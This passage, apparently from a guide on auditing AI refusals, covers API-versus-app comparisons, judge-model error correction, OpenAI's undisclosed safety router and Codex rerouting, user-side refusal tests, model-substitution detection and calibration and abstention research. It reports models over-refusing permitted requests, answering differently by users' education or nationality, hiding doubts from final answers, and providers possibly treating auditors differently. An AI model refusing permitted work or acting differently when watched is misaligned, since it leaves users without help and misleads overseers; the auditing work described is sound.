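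Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the API and the web app in *Dual Standards*, a paper in the proceedings of Free and Open Communications on the Internet (FOCI). In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both. They had to paste the web prompts in by hand because the sites blocked their automation, which helps explain why audits of apps tend to be small.

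The same question got different answers through the API and on the web. Gemini's API replies were 34% longer than its web replies on average, while ChatGPT's web replies were about twice as long as its API replies. When asked about depictions of the prophet, Gemini gave detailed history through the API and added prominent content warnings in the app.

The paper's main claim, that the apps are consistently more restrictive, has less support. For each of the 100 pairs of replies, the judges decided which one was more "moderated", meaning more filtered or cautious:

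| Judge | Gemini: app more / API more | ChatGPT: app more / API more |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the authors | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

All three judges lean the same way, but the human judges saw a difference in only 14 of the 200 pairs, and these split nine to five. Fourteen flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. The study also collected only one reply per prompt and route, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between replies from the same system. The researchers gave the API an instruction as a system prompt but had to type it into the message in the app, which may also have changed the replies.

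Steel and colleagues had a different problem in their audit of consumer apps in Canada, published in June 2026. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both their apps and their APIs, and Meta AI only as an app because it had no public API. One language model held conversations in English and French that began innocently and moved step by step towards a harmful request, and another scored the replies. ChatGPT's app resisted more of these attempts than its API did. But the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from the app's extra safeguards or from the choice of model.

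Testing an app can still be worthwhile because it can reveal filters that an audit of the underlying model alone would miss. In Meta AI, a classifier blocked harmful requests before the model could answer, and the researchers called the result blunt but effective. Such a classifier may also block harmless questions, but the Canadian audit didn't count those, so a student can't learn from it how often that happens.

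Even a test of the app doesn't reproduce what every user sees. Steel and colleagues used new accounts, whereas a regular user's account may contain memories of earlier conversations. They also reached the APIs through a broker, which could have affected the replies. A provider could in principle also recognise auditors and treat them differently.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The result of the API comparison depended on the choice of judge. The human judges rated the ChatGPT app more restrictive in 3% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 78%. Lipphardt and colleagues also tried to use Gemini as a judge, but its API blocked every attempt for safety reasons.

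Judges do much better at recognising a plain refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models from different companies classify the same replies. Across the models tested, the two judges' refusal rates for harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.99. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of prompts, one judge found 8.6% and the other 8.7%. The correlation fell to 0.36 for harmful answers, where the judges disagreed mainly over partial help and answers with disclaimers. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, but the contrast suggests that audits are most reliable for open refusals and least reliable for half-answers. That is a problem if newer models are replacing open refusals with half-answers.

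When an auditor knows how often the judge errs, a simple correction is possible. People first label a sample of replies by hand, and the auditor compares their labels with the judge's. *Sensitivity* is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals. *Specificity* is the share of true answers that it labels as answers. The refusals the judge reports then consist of the true refusals it caught and the answers it mislabelled:

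observed rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels 20% of a model's responses as refusals. The estimated true refusal rate is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or about 17.6%. The judge mislabelled more answers as refusals than refusals as answers, because there were nearly five times as many true answers as true refusals.

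The Oversight Board published what a reader needs to apply this. On 390 replies that people had labelled separately, its judge caught 201 of 206 refusals (97.6%) and correctly recognised 179 of 184 answers (97.3%). With those figures, the 14% for permissive places becomes about 12% and the 34% for restrictive places about 33%. The gap grows slightly, from 20 to 21 percentage points, so errors of this size don't threaten the finding. (The Board measured accuracy across all seven kinds of request, and the judge may have done a little better or worse on flyers and limericks.)

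The correction stops working when refusals are rare. If a judge with the Board's error rates had reported AI Watchman's 1.2% for GPT-5, the formula would give an impossible true rate of about −1.6%. A judge that wrongly labels 2.7% of answers as refusals would be expected to report at least 2.7% even if the model never refused. An auditor measuring very low rates needs either a more accurate judge or people to check every reply the judge flags.

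The correction can also mislead if the judge makes more errors on one side of a comparison. Suppose a model refuses exactly 10% of requests about each of two countries, and the judge catches 95% of refusals. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the answers about the first country and 10% of those about the second, the measured refusal rates will be 10.4% and 18.5%. One overall correction would leave most of that false gap. The Oversight Board checked for this and found no significant link between the judge's errors and the country, but the check covered only ten errors.

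### Intent, components and individual cases

An audit can show that a pattern exists without showing whether anyone intended it. The Oversight Board lists several possible causes of its result. Models may have learned from their training text to associate certain countries with the danger of criticism. Later training for safety or neutrality may have accidentally strengthened that association. Or companies may have deliberately restricted some subjects, perhaps under government pressure.

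Some of the details are evidence against a simple policy of obeying restrictive laws. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Erdoğan, although the study puts both China and Turkey in the restrictive group. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan, which protects such speech, compared with 47.5% of those about the other permissive places. The models seem more likely to be reacting to how delicate a subject appears. But a company could also have singled out certain countries, and replies alone can't rule that out. Settling the question would take internal records, such as training instructions and government requests. The Board wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests.

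Auditors can sometimes narrow down which component refused. The Oversight Board had switched off the cloud services' filters, so the refusals it counted were probably the models' own. Dai and colleagues often received an error from DeepSeek with the message "Content Exists Risk", and GPT-5 sometimes returned an error stating that OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons". Such errors suggest that a filter blocked the answer. GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary sentences, so the researchers could not tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model's training. To identify the component, auditors therefore depend largely on the labels that the provider chooses to send.

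Using a refusal rate to explain one person's refusal is even harder. Suppose an audit found that an assistant refuses 30% of questions about marine toxins. The pharmacology student would learn that such refusals are common and that trying again might work. But the auditor would have used fixed wording and a new account, and probably the API. The student may be using a homework app whose developer has banned the subject, or may have uploaded a file that set off a classifier. To find out which, the student would have to vary the question in the same app and compare the replies.

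## What a single user can test

Users can run a small audit on the real product, in their own language and with their own subscription, saved memories and account history, any of which may affect the reply. They also tend to notice changes first, because they give the same assistant the same kind of work every day.

A user runs such a test to learn whether the system withheld, filtered or substituted an answer, not to obtain the answer. Someone who keeps rewording a refused question until the system answers learns little about why it was refused, because each new version changes several things at once.

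### The ChatGPT safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models take longer to reply, but OpenAI had found in tests that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

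On 27 September, users reported that some of their messages were going to a model called `gpt-5-chat-safety`, which OpenAI had never mentioned. They had found the name in the technical data sent with each reply. A day later, Lex (2025) published 48 exchanges with ChatGPT in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. In the rerouted exchanges, a field called `model_slug` named the safety model, and another field showed that an "autoswitcher" was on.

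Lex also tried to work out what triggered the switch. The message "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was Lex's name for the assistant.) Lex concluded that the router was reacting to personal language rather than to risk, and called the evidence irrefutable. The data included the model's name, so it was good evidence of switching, but it was much weaker evidence about the trigger. The second message added both praise and a name, so either could have mattered, and Lex reported only one reply to each message, at different points in a conversation.

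OpenAI confirmed the router's existence on 28 September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the company had started testing it for "sensitive and emotional topics". The router switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. According to The Decoder, it gave no notice otherwise. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying subscribers complained that they couldn't turn the router off.

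OpenAI had disclosed its plan to switch models but not the individual switches, and Turley's description covered much more than acute distress. Naming the model on request helps only users who already suspect a switch.

OpenAI soon changed the router, which in October began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* quotes the company's promise that ChatGPT would still name the active model when asked. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the change applied only to users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without extended reasoning.

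About four months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI removed automatic routing for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relies on reporting by WIRED. The change also ended distress routing for these users, which OpenAI justified by saying its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. A free user who repeated Lex's test that winter would therefore have been testing a different system.

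### The Codex rerouting

Codex is OpenAI's programming assistant. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber who had been using it since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logging and found that `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` had written a reply, although they had been using GPT-5.3-Codex. They posted the log line on the forum Hacker News (*Ask HN*, 2026) and asked whether anyone else had seen the same thing.

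OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* gives a reason for such switches. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having high cybersecurity capability, so the company used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. It expected this to affect a very small share of traffic but acknowledged that some legitimate work could be rerouted too. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI also planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

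The switching began before users were notified of it. According to OpenAI, only the newest test version of the Codex command-line program told users about a switch, and the other versions would follow "in the next few days". A change to the program's code, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, shows that the notice could include the model the user requested, the model that answered and the reason for the switch. The only reason listed was `high_risk_cyber_activity`, but the developers wrote that they might later use the same notice for other purposes, such as managing capacity.

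The *Ask HN* poster reported that the switching returned even after they had verified their identity. In a separate discussion that usefulposter started, a commenter blamed a bug that had wrongly flagged some users and said that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. Both accounts are unconfirmed, and neither comes from OpenAI.

Users first noticed the Codex switch because the assistant felt different. A slow reply can also come from a busy server, but the logged model name made their complaint convincing.

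Later claims are harder to assess. In August 2026, users of OpenAI's forum wrote in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) that ChatGPT was labelling replies "5.6 Sol" while a hidden field named the weaker GPT-5.5 mini. One of them claimed that Codex gave worse results on a subscription than through the API. OpenAI staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, but declined to give details. They closed the thread after saying they had improved the behaviour. Their reply is consistent with some switching but doesn't confirm that any label named the wrong model.

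### Repeating, changing, comparing and reading

Suppose the pharmacology student's assistant refuses the question about tetrodotoxin. The student can start by sending the same question several times, each time in a new chat, because replies vary by chance and an earlier message in the old chat may have caused the refusal. The assistant may still have saved memories in a new chat, so the student should keep memory either on or off for every attempt and write down which.

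Next, the student can change one detail. Lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic, also blocks sodium channels, so the student can ask "How does lidocaine act on nerves?" and "How does tetrodotoxin act on nerves?" If the assistant regularly explains lidocaine but refuses tetrodotoxin, the poison's name is probably causing the refusals, since the assistant does answer questions about blocking sodium channels.

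The student should alternate the two questions instead of sending all of one and then all of the other. Otherwise a change during the session, such as a busy server or a new version of the model, could look like an effect of the wording.

The student can also send the question to a different model. If that model answers, the student learns that an answer is possible but not why the first system refused, as El Touny found with Copilot. The comparison is more useful when both models come from the same provider, because fewer things differ between them, though their knowledge, training and filters may still differ.

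Finally, the student can look for information that came with the reply. When OpenAI added the feature, The Decoder reported that the ChatGPT app showed which model wrote an answer if the user held the pointer over the "Regenerate" button. Codex users can read the logs, and developers can read the API's response fields. According to OpenAI, a block or reroute by its safety systems can appear as a message about limited access or a fallback model. The student should save the exact message instead of just noting "refused".

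| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The same question sometimes gets an answer | The system can answer, and chance or a temporary condition matters | A filter, a busy fallback model or random variation in the model |
| The assistant refuses one question and answers its near-twin | The changed detail matters | The model may know less about one of the subjects |
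| Another model answers | An answer exists | The first model may lack the knowledge |
| The data name a different model | The provider substituted the answer | A usage limit or a shortage of capacity, not necessarily a safeguard |

Usage limits are a common innocent explanation for a switch to another model. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI, 2026). A subscriber who ran many tests could therefore reach the limit and cause the switch they were looking for.

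Heavy testing can also change how the safeguards behave. For GPT-5.6, if an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from that account, including those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. Activity in Codex can affect the checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks are temporary, but further flagged requests can extend them.

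If the student sent 50 questions about poisons in an evening, the later replies might reflect the first 40 questions as much as the wording of the last ten. A few attempts spread over several days would give cleaner results. In this system the student would at least see a message while a check was running, with a button to retry the request on a faster, weaker model. OpenAI says that it won't silently switch models "through this control", which doesn't rule out silent switches for other reasons.

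### Eight refusals against two

Suppose the assistant refuses the tetrodotoxin question in 8 of 10 attempts and the lidocaine question in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the choice of drug made no difference.

There were 10 refusals in 20 attempts. If the drug didn't matter, those refusals could have fallen on any 10 of the 20 attempts with equal probability. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, the probability that exactly *k* of the refusals fall on tetrodotoxin is:

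*P*(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(10, 10 − *k*) / C(20, 10)

Of the 184,756 possible arrangements, 2,126 put at least 8 refusals on tetrodotoxin and another 2,126 put at least 8 on lidocaine. A two-sided test counts both, because the student would have found either result surprising. The probability, called the *p*-value, is 4,252 / 184,756, or about 0.023. Researchers often treat a *p*-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, so this result would meet that threshold. A split of 7 to 3 would not, because its *p*-value is about 0.18.

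The result is less impressive if the student tried many pairs and reported only the best one. With 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If each comparison had a 5% false alarm rate, a student who compared 20 poisons with 20 medicines, one pair at a time, would find at least one "significant" difference 64% of the time even if the assistant treated them all alike. Fisher's test is slightly stricter than its 5% limit with samples this small. If exactly half of the attempts in each comparison ended in refusal, the real false alarm rate would be 2.3% per comparison and about 37% over all 20, which is still far too high for one significant pair to prove much.

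The student could demand stronger evidence by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the limit to 0.0025. The 8 to 2 split would then fail, and a 9 to 1 split, with a *p*-value of about 0.001, would pass. It would be simpler to retest the most suspicious pair and ignore the earlier replies. The refusal that made the student curious shouldn't count either, because it prompted the test.

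Ten attempts can also miss a real difference. If the true refusal rates were 80% and 20%, the student would still get a *p*-value of 0.05 or higher more than a third of the time. If they were 50% and 30%, the student would get a *p*-value below 0.05 in only about one in 18 such tests, and would need roughly 100 attempts with each question to have a good chance of doing so. A single user can therefore detect a near-ban on a subject fairly easily, but would struggle to detect a moderate increase in caution.

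All these figures assume that attempts are independent. Account-level checks break this assumption, because one flagged question can make later refusals more likely. The test also can't show why the refusal rates differ.

### Detecting another model from its writing

When no field names the model, a user can look for statistical differences in the text. Gao and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Model Equality Testing* to check whether companies that rent out access to open models were serving the models Meta released or versions altered to save money.

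The tester sends the same prompts to the service under suspicion and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies from each. A single pair of replies says little because they will often differ anyway. The method instead compares how similar the replies are within each collection with how similar they are across the two. If *x* and *x′* are replies from the trusted copy, *y* and *y′* are replies from the service, and *k* is a measure of similarity, the gap between the collections is:

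gap = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Statisticians call this the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose replies within each collection average 0.60 in similarity. If replies across the collections also average 0.60, the gap is zero and there is no sign of a difference. If they average only 0.45, the gap is 0.30. To see whether chance could produce a gap that large, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random many times and measure the gap each time.

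Gao and colleagues used a simple measure that compares two texts position by position. With about ten replies per prompt, their test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 services offering Llama models, and 11 produced text that differed detectably from that of Meta's released versions. A difference doesn't prove cheating, because compressing a model to run faster can also change its text.

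Someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude lacks what a test needs most, a trusted copy of the model. The companies don't release these models, so the best available reference may be the API or replies that the user saved earlier. Both are imperfect, because the app may add a system prompt that changes the writing without changing the model, and the company may have announced an update since the user saved the replies.

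The user may not be able to sample the suspected substitute either. OpenAI didn't offer GPT-5.4 mini in ChatGPT's model menu, for example.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests work when a provider makes detection harder. A provider could use a slightly compressed version of the same model, substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise test prompts and answer those with the real model. They found that tests based on text alone were poor at detecting subtle or adaptive substitutions. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each token worked better, but many services don't provide those probabilities.

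The evidence weakens quickly when the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. If it diverts a random 10%, the gap in the formula shrinks to 0.10², or 1%, of what it would be if the other model answered everything. A safety router doesn't choose messages at random. If it reacts to emotional messages, a few dozen of those might reveal it, while a thousand questions about capital cities probably wouldn't. The user has to test the kind of message that made them suspicious, which is also the kind most likely to add flags to the account. For most people, a model name in the response data is much easier to find and use than any of these tests.

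### Tools and shared results

Testing by hand is slow, and people forget what they asked. Gazzetta's *Meet AIdas, our prototype AI bias training tool* describes a tool that sends a prompt to several models at once and displays the answers side by side, with the sources each model searched and cited. The user asks about a contested topic in neutral words, then in words that favour those in power, then in words that criticise them. If the content of the answers changes with the wording, the model may be repeating the user's point of view.

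Users of AIdas score each answer on which side it takes, the quality of its sources, whether those sources support it, and whether it holds up when they reword the question. They can export the scores as a spreadsheet and repeat the same questions months later. Gazzetta argues convincingly that this record is needed, because without an earlier answer to compare with, nobody can tell that a model has changed. The makers collected a baseline on six contested topics about Iran in December 2025.

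AIdas is a prototype available only on request, and its makers designed it to find bias in answers, not to explain why answers are missing. The student could use it to learn whether other models explain tetrodotoxin. It is less suited to checking the student's own account, because it queries the models itself and so presumably leaves out the memories and history stored in that account.

Deng and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit, a system for user-led auditing that guides people through comparing a model's outputs, discussing them with other users and writing reports that developers can act on. They tested it with users over three weeks and interviewed industry practitioners about the results. Users drew on their own experience to notice problems that a central team might not have thought to look for.

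Pooling results across users could also solve some of the statistical problems. Suppose 40 people each send the tetrodotoxin and lidocaine questions once, in random order. Both questions get the same result for 26 people, while 12 get a refusal only for tetrodotoxin and two only for lidocaine. If the choice of drug made no difference, each of those 14 mismatches would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would happen about 1.3% of the time. The result also covers 40 real accounts instead of one, and because each account sends only two questions, the test is unlikely to set off account-level checks.

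Participants have to agree to report their results before they see them. If 10,000 people ask a question and the assistant refuses 1% of them, 100 people may post screenshots while the other 9,900 post nothing, and readers will think that the provider has banned the subject.

A shared report needs enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test. OpenAI asks customers who report a mistaken block to include the exact message, the model and product, the date, time and time zone, the request's identifier if there is one, and a short description without private data. Testers should include all of this, plus the exact prompt, the language, the type of subscription, whether memory was on, and every attempt that got a normal answer.

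### Refusals that depend on who asks

Even a careful result may hold for only one person. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. They put short invented biographies before multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country. The questions came from a science exam collection and from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

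All three models gave fewer correct answers to some users described as less educated, and accuracy tended to drop most when the biography also described a non-native English speaker. One model refused to answer far more often when the biography suggested little education or a foreign background, while the other two were more consistent. In one example, Claude refused a question about nuclear bombs from a less educated user described as Russian, but chose the correct answer for a highly educated one. Jad Kabbara, one of the researchers, said of such cases that "the model clearly knows the correct answer and provides it to other users".

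The three models are several generations old, and current ones may behave better or worse. Real users also rarely begin a question with their education and nationality. But an assistant with saved memories may already have this information, and the user may not remember providing it. If a professor checks the student's complaint on their own account and gets ten good answers out of ten, this shows that the system can answer but doesn't show that the student was mistaken.

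Some differences between users are deliberate. In October 2025, OpenAI described plans to estimate whether a user is under 18 and to give minors a more protected version of ChatGPT. When the system is unsure of someone's age, it treats them as a minor until they verify their age. An adult student could get a more restricted assistant than a classmate because of a wrong guess about age.

Developers at companies that OpenAI has approved for cybersecurity work have to turn on their special access in each API request. Two developers could therefore get different replies from the same model because one left out a line of code.

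Account status can also affect the answers a user gets. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists failed login attempts, access from an unknown location and recent changes to payment details among the possible reasons for a temporary downgrade. These are unrelated to the question asked, so a student who gets worse answers while travelling may be seeing the effect of a security check.

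A student who was refused an answer can ask a few classmates to send the same question from their own accounts within the same hour. If most of them get a clear explanation, the student knows that the product can give one and that the refusal was due to chance or to something about the student's account or its history. Inventing a biography or a profession to see whether the refusal disappears would turn the test into an attempt to get around the safeguard.

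## Whether a withheld answer can be told from an uncertain one

Suppose the pharmacology student asks how people extract tetrodotoxin, and then how an obscure toxin described in a single paper acts on nerves. The assistant replies to both, "I don't have reliable information about that." It could be following a rule in the first case and lack the information in the second, but the student sees the same wording both times.

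Filtered answers are the easiest kind of missing answer for a provider to label, and some providers already mark them. Separating withheld answers from uncertain ones is harder. To label an answer "uncertain" honestly, the provider has to measure how likely the model was to be right and show that no rule caused the hesitation.

### What a confidence score should mean

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 80% of the days forecast to have an 80% chance of rain.

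If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone would usually put the number of right answers between 72 and 88, so 100 answers are too few to distinguish it from a slightly overconfident model. Testers with more data calculate the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right at 80% confidence and 60 of 100 right at 60%, the gaps are 10 points and zero, and the error is 5 points.

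A useful confidence score has to be calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its scores which answers to check.

### Three ways to estimate confidence

The simplest way to check whether a model is unsure of an answer is to ask it how likely the answer is to be right, from 0 to 100, or to tell it to answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Anyone can do this, but models tend to be overconfident. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which developers trained a model to state well-calibrated confidence. Models already in public use did worse, partly because the human preferences used in training favoured replies without hedges.

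Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave the models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and told them how much credit "I don't know" would earn. The models abstained more often when abstaining earned more credit. But under rules equivalent to gaining one point for each right answer and losing three or nine for each wrong one, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Newer models may be better at judging when to abstain.

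A tester can also estimate a model's certainty from its token probabilities. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the tester multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. For example, an answer made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer can be a single letter, GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred replies, and less so afterwards. Free-text answers are harder to assess because the same idea can be worded in several ways. "It blocks sodium channels" and "it stops sodium entering the cell" mean much the same but divide the probability between them, so the probability of either one understates the model's certainty.

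These probabilities can contain information that does not appear in the text. Chen and colleagues trained a small model only on Classical Chinese and measured its *perplexity*, which is higher when the model assigns a passage a lower probability, on 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. The average was 31 for the real events and 75 for the invented ones. Scores varied widely within each group, so a cut-off between the two would misclassify many events.

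The model's expressions of doubt did not match its probabilities. It wrote phrases such as "not known" in 8.3% of replies to familiar questions and 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones, apparently because speakers in the old texts politely claim not to know before giving a full answer. That difference is tentative, since it comes from seven snapshots of one training run. The result shows that a model can write "I don't know" as a habit of style, but we can't infer from it how ChatGPT hedges, because this model was not trained as an assistant.

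The last method, *semantic entropy*, comes from work by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar in 2023. It compares several answers to the same question:

1. Ask the question several times, each time in a new conversation.
2. Group the replies that mean the same thing, whatever their wording.
3. Find the share *p* of replies in each group, and calculate *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

If ten replies all agree, *H* is 0. If they split 8, 1 and 1, it is about 0.9, and if they split 5, 3 and 2, about 1.5. Ten different answers give the maximum, about 3.3.

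Two examples from Kalai and colleagues show where comparing repeated answers reveals uncertainty and where it fails. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which showed that it was guessing. When they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the right answer is 1. A model that keeps making the same mistake appears fairly certain when judged by how well its answers agree.

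Refusals cause the same problem. Ten copies of "I can't help with that" form a single group with an entropy of zero, just as ten confident answers do, and so do ten copies of "I don't know". The method can measure uncertainty only when the model tries to answer, but the provider most needs a label when the model gives no answer.

In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues also tried a simpler check. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

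| Model | Right answers, before and after the check | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Every model lost some right answers, but it lost more wrong ones. The student can do roughly the same by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing what the answers mean. Token probabilities are much harder to get because chat apps don't normally show them.

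### Why models guess

Some facts are too rare for a model to learn reliably. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training can be expected to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual way of grading models discourages that answer.

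Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the chance of being right is *p*, then:

expected score for guessing = *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Setting *L* = *t* / (1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *t*:

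| Confidence needed (*t*) | Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Expected score at *p* = 60% | At *p* = 80% | At *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the cost at 75% as 2, but its own formula and the 2026 paper give 3.)

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was more accurate by two percentage points, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 and the newer one −4. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit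 for "I don't know".

This explanation is convincing in part, but three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and it attributes much of the problem to public leaderboards. Developers also choose the rewards they use in training, so they don't have to wait for the leaderboards to change. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers, without a severe loss of performance when the reward was moderate.

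### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 sets of questions, and more than 35,000 of the questions have no definite answer as posed. Some have a false premise or no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram omits the dog's weight. The sets also contain answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always declining.

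The researchers tested 20 models and measured *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. A judge model sorted the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

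Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they came from, even in mathematics and science. One of them, s1.1, gave more correct answers when it had more room to reason, but it abstained no more often, and on some questions less often. The written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reported a similar result, in which models detected internally that a problem had no solution but their answers did not state this.

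The 24% comes from only two pairs of open models, results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, and all these models are now old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an improvement from changing what the training rewards, so the loss may be avoidable. The finding still matters for labels because a provider that reads only the final answer will miss doubts the model wrote down earlier.

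*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of the benchmark's prompts and pointed out that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. The benchmark would count the student's question about an obscure toxin as answerable because an answer exists, even if the model has never learned it. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise when it hasn't learned an answer.

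*PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer by asking about concepts that don't exist. It presents evidence that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare real ones, which would make invented toxins a fair stand-in for obscure ones. Researchers usually test policy refusals separately. *RefusalBench* (2025), for example, covers refusals caused by unreliable information and explicitly excludes those caused by safety policy. Separate tests make sense for measuring each skill, but they don't show whether anyone can tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

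### Marking the reason as the model writes

A developer can train a model to state the type of each reply before writing it. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, did this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They started each training example with a special token, one for refusals and another for answers. A second version had five refusal tokens, one for each of Brahman and colleagues' categories: unsafe, incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanizing. An app could read the token and turn it into a notice.

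The token's probability also serves as a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be before the model refuses. In one example, the model was asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". It corrected the false premise when the threshold was low, but replied that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when the threshold was high. The developer can therefore change both the label and the answer without changing the model itself.

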